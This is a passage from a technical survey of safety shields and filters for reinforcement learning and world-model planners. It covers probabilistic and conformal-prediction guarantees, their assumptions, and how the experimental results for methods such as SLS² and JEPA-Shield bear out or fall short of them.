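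The theorem requires a finite number of safety-relevant states, correct labels for the predicates in each state, and samples for every state and action. Samples alone can't show that a transition is impossible. However often a push succeeds, the confidence interval for the probability of an unseen slip still extends above zero, and over an unlimited run any positive risk rules out a guarantee that the constraint always holds. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition. If the minimum is 1%, about 370 identical outcomes are enough to rule out a second outcome at 95% confidence. If the designer instead knows which transitions are possible, they supply the same list of outcomes that the classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues requires, and the data are used only to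 estimate their probabilities.

The experiments used two versions each of three simulated environments: a media-streaming buffer, a grid with bombs, and *Pacman*. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, and set the overall confidence at 95%. For *Pacman*, the shield used only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost, which gives 4,624 states. It did not use the coins, which can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways. In one version of the grid, an agent that hit a bomb had to reach a medic within ten steps and stay with a medic for one more. The automaton for this rule has 22 states.

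The robust shields met the required probability, and their rewards approached those of a shield that used the exact model as the number of samples increased. Shields built from single estimates often fell short of the required probability with few or moderate numbers of samples. In a slippery version of *Pacman*, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit, so none could be tested.

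However, four of the six tests allowed violations in up to half of all runs, which is far from a hard constraint. The evaluations were also only 15 episodes each, so they are weaker evidence of safety than the theorem. In ordinary *Pacman*, for example, the limit was 5%, and an agent that violates the rule in exactly 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 without a violation.

### What a clean record is worth

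Suppose a robot makes the same push 1,000 times without a slip. If the true slip rate were 0.3%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no slips. At 95% confidence, the trials rule out only rates above 0.3%. If every step carries a 0.3% risk, the risk over 100 steps is 26%. To bring that figure down to 1%, the robot needs about 29,800 trials without a slip.

These numbers are for one push and one kind of slip. The 3×3 grid has 33 combinations of cell and action, and without any knowledge of the dynamics, each could lead to any of nine cells, giving 297 transitions. The method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has to divide the 5% chance of error among all of them. After 1,000 clean trials of each combination, the intervals still allow a slip rate of 0.93% per step, or a 61% chance of a slip over 100 steps. Reducing that 61% to 1% takes about 93,400 clean trials of each combination,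 or 3.1 million in all, which is almost a year at one trial every ten seconds. A simulator can run that many trials easily, but the guarantee then applies only to the simulator.

### Using what is known about the dynamics

Estimating a model by counting observed transitions requires separate data for each state and action. Assuming a particular form for the dynamics reduces the data needed, because a measurement in one state then provides information about others.

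*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes that the dynamics are smooth and models them with a Gaussian process, which predicts a mean and a variance that is larger where data are scarce. The shield's recoverability check is like Bastani's, but it surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that reflects the model's uncertainty. All the ellipsoids must lie in the safe region, and the last one must also lie in the set where the backup policy can keep the system indefinitely.

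The proof gives each step a small probability of failure and adds these up. A tolerance of 0.0001 per step gives a total of 10% over 1,000 steps. The total can stay finite even over an endless run if the tolerance shrinks fast enough at each step. This is one way to deal with the fragility of "always", but it makes the shield stricter as time passes.

This proof requires strong assumptions. The designer must supply the backup policy and its safe set in advance, even though the dynamics are supposed to be unknown. The model's error estimates must be reliable, and the predicted states must be close to normally distributed, which Goodall and Belardinelli check only by experiment. The ellipsoids are also smaller than the stated tolerance requires, because their size is calculated with the formula for a single variable. With four state variables, an ellipsoid designed to exclude one state in 100,000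 excludes about one in 900.

In ten simulated control tasks, the shielded agent had some violations early in training, before the model had enough data, but none at the end. Shielding sometimes reduced performance a great deal. In a task that rewarded moving a cart while balancing a pole, the shielded agent scored 31, while an agent trained to limit its average number of violations scored 152 and stayed safe 98% of the time. The hopping robot, which has 11 observed variables, never fell, but the shield overrode the agent at every step, so every action came from a backup controller that Goodall and Belardinelli had derived from the simulator's own dynamics.

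Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, assume more about the equations to get a firmer proof. An expert writes the equations with unknown parameters and uses a proof assistant to prove that the controller is safe for every value within stated bounds. While the system runs, statistical inference narrows the bounds, so the shield permits more actions. The original proof still applies because it covers the narrower range.

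In one of their examples, a train must stop before a given point on the track. Its actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If B is the strongest braking command, the train can brake at a rate of at least θB − φ, calculated with the lowest possible θ and the highest possible φ. Suppose the train is moving at 20 m/s and B is 1 m/s². If θ is only known to be at least 0.6 and φ at most 0.1, the shield uses a braking rate of 0.5 m/s² and reserves 400 m for stopping. Once measurements show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.05, it reserves only 235 m.

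A shield like this could handle the wet road where the car failed in the earlier example, provided that the initial bounds included wet brakes. Because the measurements are noisy, the inferred bounds still have a small chance of being wrong, so the guarantee is probabilistic. The proof also assumes that the form of the equation is correct and that the size of the noise is known. Feng and colleagues argue that these assumptions are easier to check than those behind shields based on Gaussian processes. But their method requires an expert to write the equations, and nobody can do that for the latent state of a vision network.

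An older approach reconstructs a finite automaton from recorded runs and then solves the safety game on it, as Alshiekh and colleagues do with a hand-written abstraction. Their theorem applies only if the learned automaton includes everything the real system can do. Otherwise, the shield may permit an action whose dangerous outcome is missing from the recordings. More recordings make such gaps less likely but can't rule them out unless the minimum probability of any possible outcome is known.

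### Sampling futures from a neural world model

A planner that works from camera images can't count transitions, because it almost never sees exactly the same latent state twice. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) extends the argument behind the Hε bound to this case. Its method builds on the earlier latent shielding method and uses the world model DreamerV3. DreamerV3 predicts a distribution over next latent states, so repeated rollouts from the same state can produce different futures.

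Goodall and Belardinelli add an output that predicts whether a latent state breaks the rule, and train it on frames with correct safety labels. The rule is a condition that must hold at every step up to a horizon, such as "not hit and not out of oxygen". The fixed horizon avoids the problem with endless runs, but limits which rules a designer can express. A rule like φ would require running an automaton alongside the model.

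When the agent proposes an action, the shield samples 512 rollouts that start with this action and then follow the agent's policy. The model predicts 15 steps, and another network estimates the danger up to step 30. The shield permits the action if at least 99% of the rollouts look safe. Otherwise a backup policy takes over. The 99% threshold is based on a true risk limit of 10%, with nine percentage points of that reserved for errors in the estimate.

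The proof splits the allowance equally between sampling error and model error. The paper's formula gives only about 75% confidence per check that 512 rollouts keep the sampling error within 4.5 points. Under the Hε bound, the total-variation distance must be at most 0.15% at every state to keep the model error within 4.5 points over 30 steps.

The 2023 paper states a condition that is twice as loose, and its proof is mistaken because it compares how much time the model and the world spend in each state on average, while a run fails if it is unsafe at any single step. In the example with a risk of 0.001 per step, the proof implies a gap of at most 5% over 100 steps, but the actual gap is 9.5%. The follow-up by Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, uses a different measure of distance,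 and its condition does imply the 0.15% limit.

Even a correct check covers only the next 30 steps. A run of 300 steps contains ten such periods, and a 10% risk in each compounds to 65% over the run. The backup policy is another learned network, trained to avoid predicted violations. It has no proof of safety, and the guarantee does not cover what happens after it takes over.

The experiments do show a benefit. Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents on five Atari games for 10 million steps each and counted the violations during training:

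| Game | DreamerV3 alone | With a penalty | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shielded agent had fewer violations than the other two in every game, and its best scores were about as high or higher. But each result comes from a single training run, and thousands of violations remained. In *Enduro*, two agents without a world model or a shield did better than the shielded one.

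In 2024, Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks in which agents steered a vehicle using camera images, with five training runs per task. At first, the agent's policy kept choosing the most direct route through a hazard and the shield kept braking, so they added a penalty to the policy's training. With the simplest penalty, violations in the three tasks fell by 63%, 43% and 60% compared with an agent that had only a penalty, while average returns fell by 10%, 33% and 21%.

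Neither paper measures whether the world model meets the 0.15% limit. For small, finite environments, the 2023 paper gives a formula for how much data would ensure it. With five actions and four possible next states, the formula requires about 48 million trials of each action in each state. For image-based models, Goodall and Belardinelli instead point to the training objective of DreamerV3, which reduces the difference between the latent state the model predicts and the one it computes after seeing the next frame. They prove that the error about the underlying state cannot exceed this difference if the latent state retains everything relevant from the past.

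A low training loss shows only that the model's error is small on average over the states the agent has visited, while the theorem requires a bound on the error at every state. The 2024 paper calls this assumption quite strong and suggests that closeness in the safety-relevant states might be enough. However, a well-shielded agent rarely visits those states, so the model has the least data about them. Conformal prediction avoids the need for a bound at every state by measuring the model's errors on held-out data.

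## Proofs for latent world models calibrated on held-out data

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out data to bound its error on the next case with a chosen probability. It works for any network, but the next case must resemble the held-out cases in a precise sense, which is hard to ensure when a planner chooses the next case.

### From ranked errors to a bound

Suppose a model predicts the gap d between the cube and the centre cell, and the designer holds back nine pushes to test it. The model's errors on these pushes, sorted by size, are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11 and 15 mm. The robot then makes a tenth push. If the ten pushes are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, the tenth error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is at most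 11 mm. A planner could therefore use 11 mm as its safety margin for this push, with at most a 20% chance that the error is larger.

This method is called split conformal prediction. In general, the designer computes a score, such as the size of the error, for each of n calibration cases and chooses an error level α. The bound is the kth smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 cases and an error level of 5%, 1,001 × 0.95 is 950.95, so the bound is the 951st smallest score. With too few cases, k is larger than n and there is no finite bound. At 5%, the minimum is 19 cases.

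Cases drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable. The argument uses only the ranking, so the bound is valid even if the model is poor. A poor model gives a wide bound, which leaves the planner fewer plans that satisfy the safety constraint.

However, the probability is an average over situations. Suppose 4% of pushes start in cell 1, where the table is slippery, and the model gets every one of them badly wrong. A 95% bound can still be valid because it holds for the other 96%, even though it fails for every push that starts in cell 1. The probability is also an average over calibration sets. With 1,000 independent cases, the coverage from a particular set is usually within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%.

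### SLS²: a tube around the planned latent states

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, apply conformal prediction to a planner that works towards a goal image. Their system, SLS², trains its own encoder and keeps the latent state small. In the safety tests it has 10 or 24 numbers, half of which describe the current image and half the change since the previous one. A network f predicts the next latent state from the current state s and the action u, and the real next state is

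s_{k+1} = f(s_k, u_k) + e_k

where e_k is the prediction error at step k. Each error gets the score

r = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e

where the matrix Σ describes how large the model's errors tend to be in each direction of latent space. If errors in the first coordinate are typically twice as large as those in the second, an error of 2 in the first scores the same as an error of 1 in the second. All errors with a score of at most q form an ellipsoid. Nath and colleagues fit Σ on half of the calibration data and use the other half to set q by ranking. A badly fitted Σ makes the ellipsoid larger than necessary but not invalid.

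An error can fall outside the ellipsoid at any of a plan's T steps, so SLS² limits the total risk to δ by allowing each step a risk of δ/T. A total risk of 5% over 20 steps allows 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 calibration cases. With exactly 399, q is the largest score among them. The experiments had 40,000 to 100,000 cases for setting q.

The planner must also work out how errors accumulate. If the latent state is a single number, errors are at most 0.1 per step, and deviations from the plan persist, the state may be 0.3 away from the plan after three steps. A feedback controller that removes half of the existing deviation at each step reduces this limit to 0.175, and the deviation never exceeds 0.2 however many steps follow. SLS² uses system level synthesis, which chooses the planned actions and the feedback together and computes the set of states that the errors could produce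 at each step. These sets form a tube around the plan.

A second network gives each latent state a safety score c, which should be positive when the state satisfies the constraint. The planner requires

c(z_k) ≥ η + τ_k

at every step, where z_k is the part of the planned latent state that describes the image. The margin τ_k is a linear estimate of how far the score could fall within the tube. For example, if the score falls by 2 for each unit of deviation, a tube that extends 0.175 from the plan gives a margin of 0.35. The threshold η allows for the mistakes of the scoring network.

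Finally, the whole tube must stay inside an in-domain region, an ellipsoid that contains 90% of the calibration latent states. This keeps the plan in the part of latent space where the designer has data on the model's errors.

### What Theorem 1 covers

Theorem 1 of *Pixels to Proofs* states that the latent states and the actions stay inside their tubes for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. Apart from setting q at the level δ/T, it has three premises:

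1. At every step, the score of the actual error is exchangeable with the calibration scores.
2. The error ellipsoid at the state and action that actually occur fits inside the one the planner used for that step.
3. For every sequence of errors within the planner's ellipsoids, the feedback keeps a linearised version of the model inside the tube.

By the first premise, the error at each step falls outside its ellipsoid with probability at most δ/T, so the probability that this happens at any of the T steps is at most δ. If it happens at none of them, the planner has allowed for every error.

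The second premise holds automatically in two of the three test tasks, where Σ is the same everywhere. In the third task, Σ comes from a network and varies with the state, so the premise has to be assumed. The proof has a gap at the third premise because f is not linear. The calibrated error measures the difference between the world and f, but the tube also has to cover the difference between f and its linear approximation, which the proof does not account for. The planner also runs only one round of optimisation per step to save time, so its plans may not satisfy all the constraints exactly.

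The theorem also concerns only latent states. The threshold η links these states to the physical constraint, and Nath and colleagues calibrate it separately on held-out images that violate the constraint. This calibration limits the chance that a single violating image looks safe, but not the chance that this happens somewhere along a trajectory. Theorem 1 doesn't include the calibration guarantee.

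The guarantee also covers only the five or ten steps of each plan, which is between a tenth and half a second at the recorded frame rates. The optimisation does not require a safe continuation to exist after the last step, so the next planning problem may have no solution.

### Results for SLS²

Nath and colleagues ran the safety tests in simulation, with 35 random start-goal pairs per task. In Reacher, a two-joint arm had to keep its second joint out of a range of angles. In Cube, an arm had to carry a cube without raising the gripper above 9 cm. In Rope, two arms had to move a rope over a bump. Two ablations kept the constraint but dropped the tubes and their margins, and one also dropped the in-domain region. They also tested a learned reachability filter that corrects actions in latent space. The table shows the percentage of runs without a violation.

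| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100 | 94.29 | 100 |
| No tubes, with in-domain region | 100 | 30.56 | 69.44 |
| No tubes, no in-domain region | 100 | 25.00 | 77.78 |
| Learned filter | 100 | 0 | 37.14 |
| No constraint | 0 | 0 | 54.29 |

The tubes account for most of the improvement. On Cube, the ablations' plans kept the gripper below 9 cm, but small prediction errors took it over the limit in most runs. The in-domain region alone slightly improved safety on Cube and slightly reduced it on Rope. Caution made SLS² somewhat less successful on Rope, where it reached the goal in 88.57% of runs and the planner without a constraint reached it in all of them.

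The samples are so small that even 35 safe runs out of 35 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 8% at 95% confidence. The theorem's guarantee is also weak at the error levels used, which were 10% for Reacher and Cube and 40% for Rope. If these levels apply to a whole plan, the tube on Rope may fail 40% of the time. If they apply to each step, adding them up over ten steps leaves no guarantee on Cube or Rope. The Rope system also ran on real robot arms, but only to test the planner without its safety constraints.

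### JEPA-Shield: constraints checked in physical space

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) also predicts in latent space but checks the constraints in physical space. Its tasks are parking a car, or a tractor with a trailer, using overhead images. The vehicle must avoid obstacles and stay within the workspace, and the trailer must not jackknife.

A frozen world model predicts the latent states for a proposed sequence of actions. A second network converts these states into positions and headings relative to the vehicle's current pose. A third network marks the unsafe areas in the current image. Kim and colleagues trained the second and third networks on labels from the simulator.

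Each calibration case is a whole trajectory, and its score is

R = max over h and d of |error in coordinate d at step h| / σ_{h,d}

where σ_{h,d} is the largest error in that coordinate and at that step in the training data. Dividing by σ keeps the larger errors at distant steps from dominating. With 1,000 held-out trajectories and α at 5%, the bound q̂ is the 951st smallest score. The motion tube at step h contains every pose within q̂σ_{h,d} of the prediction in each coordinate d. If q̂ is 0.8, for example, and σ for the forward position is 0.05 m at the first step and 0.6 m at the last, the tube extends 0.04 m from the prediction at first and 0.48 m at the end.

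Because the score is the largest error over the whole trajectory, a single bound covers all the steps together. Unlike in SLS², the designer doesn't need to divide the error level among the steps. Proposition 1 states that the real trajectory stays inside the tube at every step with probability at least 1 − α. It assumes that the designer fixed the networks and the scales σ independently of the calibration cases, and that the new case is exchangeable with them.

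A constraint passes only if it holds for every pose in the tube. This matters most for the trailer, since an error of 3° in the heading of a 5 m trailer shifts its rear end by 26 cm. A program could use the same tubes to check rules with memory, such as the running example's φ. It would run the automaton pessimistically, counting a check-in only if the whole tube lies in cell 2 and a violation if any part of the tube touches the centre too early. Neither SLS² nor JEPA-Shield includes tests with such a rule.

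The shield then applies a backup test similar to Bastani's. It takes the first h steps of a proposed plan and adds a stopping manoeuvre. The combined plan is valid if every constraint holds for every tube along the way and the last tube contains only safe states in which the vehicle is at rest. The shield starts from a plan that only stops, tests h = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keeps the longest plan before the first failure.

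Like the planner of Zhao and colleagues, this one takes weighted averages of sampled candidates, but it shields each candidate first. It also shields the final average, because the average of two safe plans can be unsafe. If one plan passes a parked car on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may hit the car.

Proposition 2 states that the returned plan satisfies the physical constraints at every step up to the horizon, with probability at least 1 − α. It has these premises:

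- The initial stopping plan passes the backup test.
- The constraint check with the decoded obstacles is conservative, meaning that it never overstates how safe a pose is.
- The premises of Proposition 1 hold for the plan that the shield finally keeps, including its backup.
- The vehicle carries out the plan without replanning.

### The parking trials

Kim and colleagues tested each system on 96 parking scenarios in each of three settings: a simple simulated car park, the same car park with a tractor and trailer, and a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park. A trial counted as unsafe if it contained any violation. Safe trials that ended too far from the goal counted as failures. The table gives success rates in percent.

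| Planner | Car | Tractor and trailer | Photorealistic car |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA-Shield | 84.4 | 82.3 | 99.0 |
| Shield without conformal tubes | 78.1 | 72.9 | 97.9 |
| No shield | 75.0 | 60.4 | 84.4 |
| Penalty on predicted clearance | 29.2 | 35.4 | 57.3 |

JEPA-Shield had no violations in 288 trials. Without the conformal tubes, the shield checked only the predicted trajectory, and some trials in the first two settings were unsafe. Without any shield, 34.4% of the trailer trials were unsafe. A planner that added a large penalty when a learned network predicted a collision was unsafe in 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% of trials in the three settings. In these tests, shielding improved both safety and success, partly because a trial with a collision can't count as a success.

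If the 288 trials are independent and alike, they show at 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below about 1%. But the three settings differ, and the 96 trials in each show only that its violation rate is below about 3%.

This record is better than one would expect from the proof. One successful trailer manoeuvre took 25.4 seconds, and the system replans every 0.2 seconds, so it made about 127 plans. With a 5% risk in each, the summed risk exceeds 100%, so the proof gives no guarantee for the whole manoeuvre. But a vehicle that leaves its tube doesn't necessarily hit anything, and the system executes only the first 0.2 seconds of each plan before it takes a new image.

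The experiments differ from Proposition 2 in other ways. Bastani's induction works because a backup plan that passes the test once remains valid at the next step. In JEPA-Shield, each new image produces new tubes and a new obstacle map, so a previously valid backup may fail the test. The algorithm then returns a failure instead of a plan. The proposition also covers only the ends of the 0.2-second action blocks, and a vehicle at the top speed of 1.5 m/s moves 30 cm between them. The conformal bound covers motion errors but not errors in the obstacle map. If the third network misses the corner of a parked trailer, the vehicle can hit it even when every tube is correct.

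### Image goals over longer distances

The planner in JEPA-Shield receives the goal as a position and heading relative to the vehicle, not as an image. Kim and colleagues tested image goals separately, using the same type of world model and a cross-entropy search.

| Distance to goal | Success rate across the three settings |
|---|---|
| 1.0–1.2 m | 96.9–100% |
| 2.4 m | 30.2–33.3% |
| 4.0 m | 0–20.8% |

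The trajectories differ across the three distances, so distance may not be the only cause. But the full parking tasks, which start 6.8 to 11.8 m from the goal, gave a similar result. This planner and DINO-WM never succeeded in the first two settings, and in the photorealistic one they succeeded in 1.0% and 6.3% of trials, respectively. Kim and colleagues suggest that latent distance gives useful guidance near the goal but becomes unreliable farther away.

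SLS² does better with image goals, although on different tasks. Without safety constraints, it reached the goal in 83.5% of runs on Reacher, 91.5% on Cube and 93.75% on Rope, but 51.54% on Push-T, which requires a long series of pushes. Nath and colleagues attribute the lower figure to using straight-line distance in latent space, which doesn't reflect how many moves separate two states. JEPA-Shield's strong results therefore come from a system whose goal is as exact as its constraints, and loose goals remain a weak point over longer distances.

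### The planner chooses the case

Both proofs depend most on exchangeability. Kim and colleagues calibrated with actions recorded from experts and controllers, taking one case from each held-out trajectory. In the trailer task, however, the planner generates 640 candidates in each of six rounds and moves towards those with the best predicted outcomes. If each of 640 candidates had a 5% chance of escaping its tube, about 32 would do so. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover all candidates at once, and that applying it to the chosen plan requires the further assumption that this plan is exchangeable with the calibration cases.

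The danger depends on how the planner scores the unsafe candidates that the shield misses. Suppose 40 of the 640 candidates would clip a parked trailer, and for 5% of these the prediction is wrong in a way that hides the collision. The shield catches 38 and passes two. A planner that picked at random among the safe-looking candidates would rarely choose either one. But if clipping the trailer is the shortest way into the space, those two may score highest. The final check may not catch the collision, because it uses the same model and can repeat the error.

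SLS² has the same problem. Nath and colleagues calibrated it on expert rollouts and argue that transitions during planning are similar. According to an appendix, they also trained the models on these rollouts, although the main text describes the calibration data as held out. If the model had trained on the calibration transitions themselves, its errors on them would be smaller than on new ones.

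*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains how errors that are rare in the data can become common in the chosen plans. The search concentrates on action sequences that the errors make look better than they are. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) supports this with an experiment that executed the plan after every round of the search to test whether further search improved it. In 7 of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The model's confidence increased as the plans got worse.

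*CriticJEPA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a planner that improves its actions by following gradients. Across 720 saved situations and up to 90 rounds, the extra optimisation mainly improved the model's score for the actions, not the result of executing them. According to *Search or Scoring?* (2026), the effect depends on the model's accuracy. While the model's errors are small, planning usually fails because the search never sampled the right action. As the errors grow, the cross-entropy search selects the actions that the model overrates most, and a larger search makes this worse.

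*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the return that the model predicted for each executed plan with the return that followed. The predictions were too high by nearly the same amount for every planner, between 2.05 and 2.19 at the shortest horizon, and the paper found no evidence that its combined gradient and sampling method exploited the model more than sampling alone. This is some evidence against the idea that gradients are especially dangerous. But every planner optimised against the model, so the result can't show that optimisation itself is harmless.

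These studies mostly measure progress on the task, and an error that makes a plan look closer to the goal need not make it look safer. But a shield adds a second kind of selection, because it interrupts plans whose errors make them look dangerous and passes plans whose errors make them look safe.

One defence is to keep the search close to the data. *Back on Track* (2026) samples actions near those of an existing policy, which reduces exploitation of the model but doesn't eliminate it. The in-domain region in SLS² has a similar purpose, but it tests only the predicted states. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* points out that novelty scores in general have this weakness, because the planner has already optimised the predicted trajectory to look as if it reaches the goal. The paper instead proposes a round-trip check, which compares a plan with its own prediction and needs no retraining.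 In one test, the planner with this check scored 0.76, compared with 0.82 for a model fine-tuned on corrected labels.

### Calibrating for a different distribution

Earlier conformal planners largely avoided this problem because they predicted something the robot didn't control. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) puts bounds around the predicted paths of other agents, such as pedestrians, and assumes these paths follow the same distribution in calibration and in use. If pedestrians walk the same way whatever the robot does, the robot can search any number of plans without changing the prediction errors. A latent world model predicts the results of the robot's own actions, so its errors change with the plan.

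The same difficulty arises when pedestrians react to the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls it a chicken-and-egg problem. A new policy changes how people move, which requires new calibration data, and the new error bound changes the policy again. The paper proposes updating the policy in rounds and using a version of conformal prediction that allows for a limited change in the data.

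Such robust versions need a limit on how far the new distribution may differ from the old one. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes methods in which the designer states this limit as a statistical distance, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the idea to changes such as denser traffic or poorer visibility. If the total-variation distance is at most 3%, coverage falls by at most 3 percentage points, so a designer who wants 95% coverage calibrates at 98%. With 1,000 cases, the bound is then the 981st smallest score instead of the 951st. If the distance can be 5% or more, no finite bound is enough to guarantee 95% coverage.

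This works for modest changes in traffic, but a planner's choices can shift the distribution much further. If the planner always picked from the 5% of cases that fall outside their tubes, the distance from the calibration distribution would be 95%.

Another approach is to cover every candidate in the planner's first round. The designer calibrates with actions drawn from the planner's initial sampling distribution and sets an error level of 5%/640 for each of the 640 candidates. All of them then stay inside their tubes with 95% probability, so the guarantee holds whichever one the planner picks. This requires at least 12,799 calibration cases and makes the tubes wider. The guarantee doesn't carry over to the next round, because the planner then samples around the best-scoring candidates, and that distribution depends on the model's errors. Similarly, *Skill-JEPA* (2026) proves a bound on the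 model's error for a planner's first candidates and notes that the bound no longer applies directly once the planner refines its search.

A designer could also calibrate the complete planner by fixing the tube width in advance, running the planner on held-out tasks, carrying out each chosen plan to the end and ranking the errors. If the resulting bound is no wider than the tubes the planner used, it covers the plans the planner chooses on new tasks of the same kind. Some test plans may cause crashes, so this method suits a simulator better than a real vehicle. The 288 parking trials are a partial substitute because they tested the complete system with all its replanning, but they measured violations, not tube coverage.

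### Adjusting the bound while the system runs

Adaptive conformal prediction does not assume exchangeability. It widens the bound after an error exceeds it and narrows the bound when errors are small, so the long-run share of errors that exceed the bound approaches the chosen level. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains that such methods replace the guarantee at each time step with one on long-term coverage.

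*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) builds a shield on this idea for robots whose mass, friction or other properties change between episodes. The shield estimates the current dynamics from recent transitions, predicts the next state for several candidate actions, and subtracts a margin based on the adaptive bound. If no candidate passes, it executes the one with the best safety score.

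Their theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

where δ is the error level and ε̄ is an unknown number between 0 and 1 that reflects how often no safe action is available. If there always is one, the limit is δ. At the 2% used in the experiments, that still allows an average of 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If ε̄ is 0.1, the limit is 11.8%. The theorem also assumes that the error bound holds with probability 1 − δ at each step, which is more than adaptive methods guarantee. In simulated tests with dynamics outside the training range, the method generally offered a better balance of reward and safety than six other algorithms, but an average rate of violations is not a hard constraint.

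### Keeping the learned model out of the proof

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, avoid the problem by using the learned model only to rank candidates. The model predicts each candidate's progress and risk, with calibrated probabilities. A separate shield with no learned parts decides which candidates the robot may execute. It checks properties such as joint limits, stopping distance and collisions against a hand-written model of the robot and a map of its surroundings. If the shield rejects every candidate, the robot stops.

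Their Proposition 1 states that the executed action always passes the shield's checks, however wrong the learned model is. More search by the planner therefore doesn't weaken this guarantee. But the guarantee is the same kind as Bastani's, and it depends on the hand-written model and the map being conservative.

Zhong and colleagues tested the system in a simulator, with 600 episodes for each version. The full system succeeded 7 percentage points more often than the shield alone and 3 points more often than the ranking alone, but the second difference was not statistically significant. They calibrated the collision predictor's threshold to catch 90% of collisions on validation data, but it caught 86% on the test data.

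In another version, the system chose at random among the candidates that passed the shield. Collisions still occurred in 7% of episodes, so the shield's checks missed some collisions even in a simulator.

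## Experiments with learned safety filters that carry no proof

Zhong and colleagues keep the learned model out of the safety check. Other researchers instead learn everything from data, including what counts as a failure. Their filters can handle failures that nobody knows how to describe in equations, such as sweets spilling out of a bag, but the only evidence that they work comes from trials.

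### Latent shielding

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding, which Goodall and Belardinelli later tried to support with a proof. Both versions use a learned world model and a small learned network that labels latent states as safe or unsafe. The 2021 paper uses the world model from Dreamer, the predecessor of DreamerV3.

The shield also intervenes when too many sampled rollouts of the proposed action contain a state flagged as unsafe. But it has no trained backup policy, so it tries other actions until it finds a safe rollout, and if it finds none, it acts at random. In the grid tasks it sampled 20 rollouts of two steps each. With a threshold of 15%, four unsafe rollouts are enough to trigger it.

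Early in training, the untrained network in a shield like this may label every state unsafe and keep the agent from exploring. He et al. therefore start without the shield and phase it in.

They tested the method on grids that the agent sees as images, with red squares to avoid, and on a car with controls that sometimes stick, which must stop near the edge of a cliff. The table gives the average number of violations per test episode over five trained agents. The last column gives the results for a shield that looks ahead by running the simulator itself.

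| Task | No shield | Latent shield | Shield with simulator access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Random grids | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The latent shield removed most of the violations on the grids, but its learned model made it less effective than the shield with simulator access, which removed all of them. The latent shield helped less during training, when violations on the random grids fell only from 15,309 to 14,018, partly because the agent has to enter unsafe states to learn what they look like. He and colleagues state that safety in the real environment is not guaranteed and depends on how accurately the model captures the true dynamics.

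### The safety Bellman equation

A latent shield looks only a few steps ahead. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, has no such limit, and it plays the same role for continuous systems as the winning region of Alshiekh and colleagues does for finite ones. It starts from a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative in failure states. The value V(s) is the smallest margin that the system will ever reach from s if it acts as safely as possible. In the language of signal temporal logic, V is the best robustness score for "always ℓ ≥ 0" that any policy can achieve. It satisfies the safety Bellman equation

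V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows action a. If V(s) is negative, the system is doomed to fail whatever it does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

For example, suppose a robot arm handles an open bag of sweets that can be in four states:

| State | ℓ | Possible next states | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting on the table | 3 | resting, held | 3 |
| Held | 2 | resting, held, tipping | 2 |
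| Tipping | 1 | spilled | −1 |
| Spilled | −1 | spilled | −1 |

The computation of V starts with V equal to ℓ in every state and applies the equation until no value changes. The tipping bag can only spill, so its value becomes min(1, −1) = −1. The best next state from the held state is resting, which gives min(2, 3) = 2. The other two values don't change, and a second pass changes nothing.

A safety filter built on V executes a proposed action if the next state has a positive value. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes the action that leads to the highest value. If the arm is holding the bag and the proposed action is to yank it, the next state would be tipping, so the filter blocks it. The fallback then puts the bag back on the table, because that leads to a state with a value of 3 rather than 2, which is safe but undoes progress on the task.

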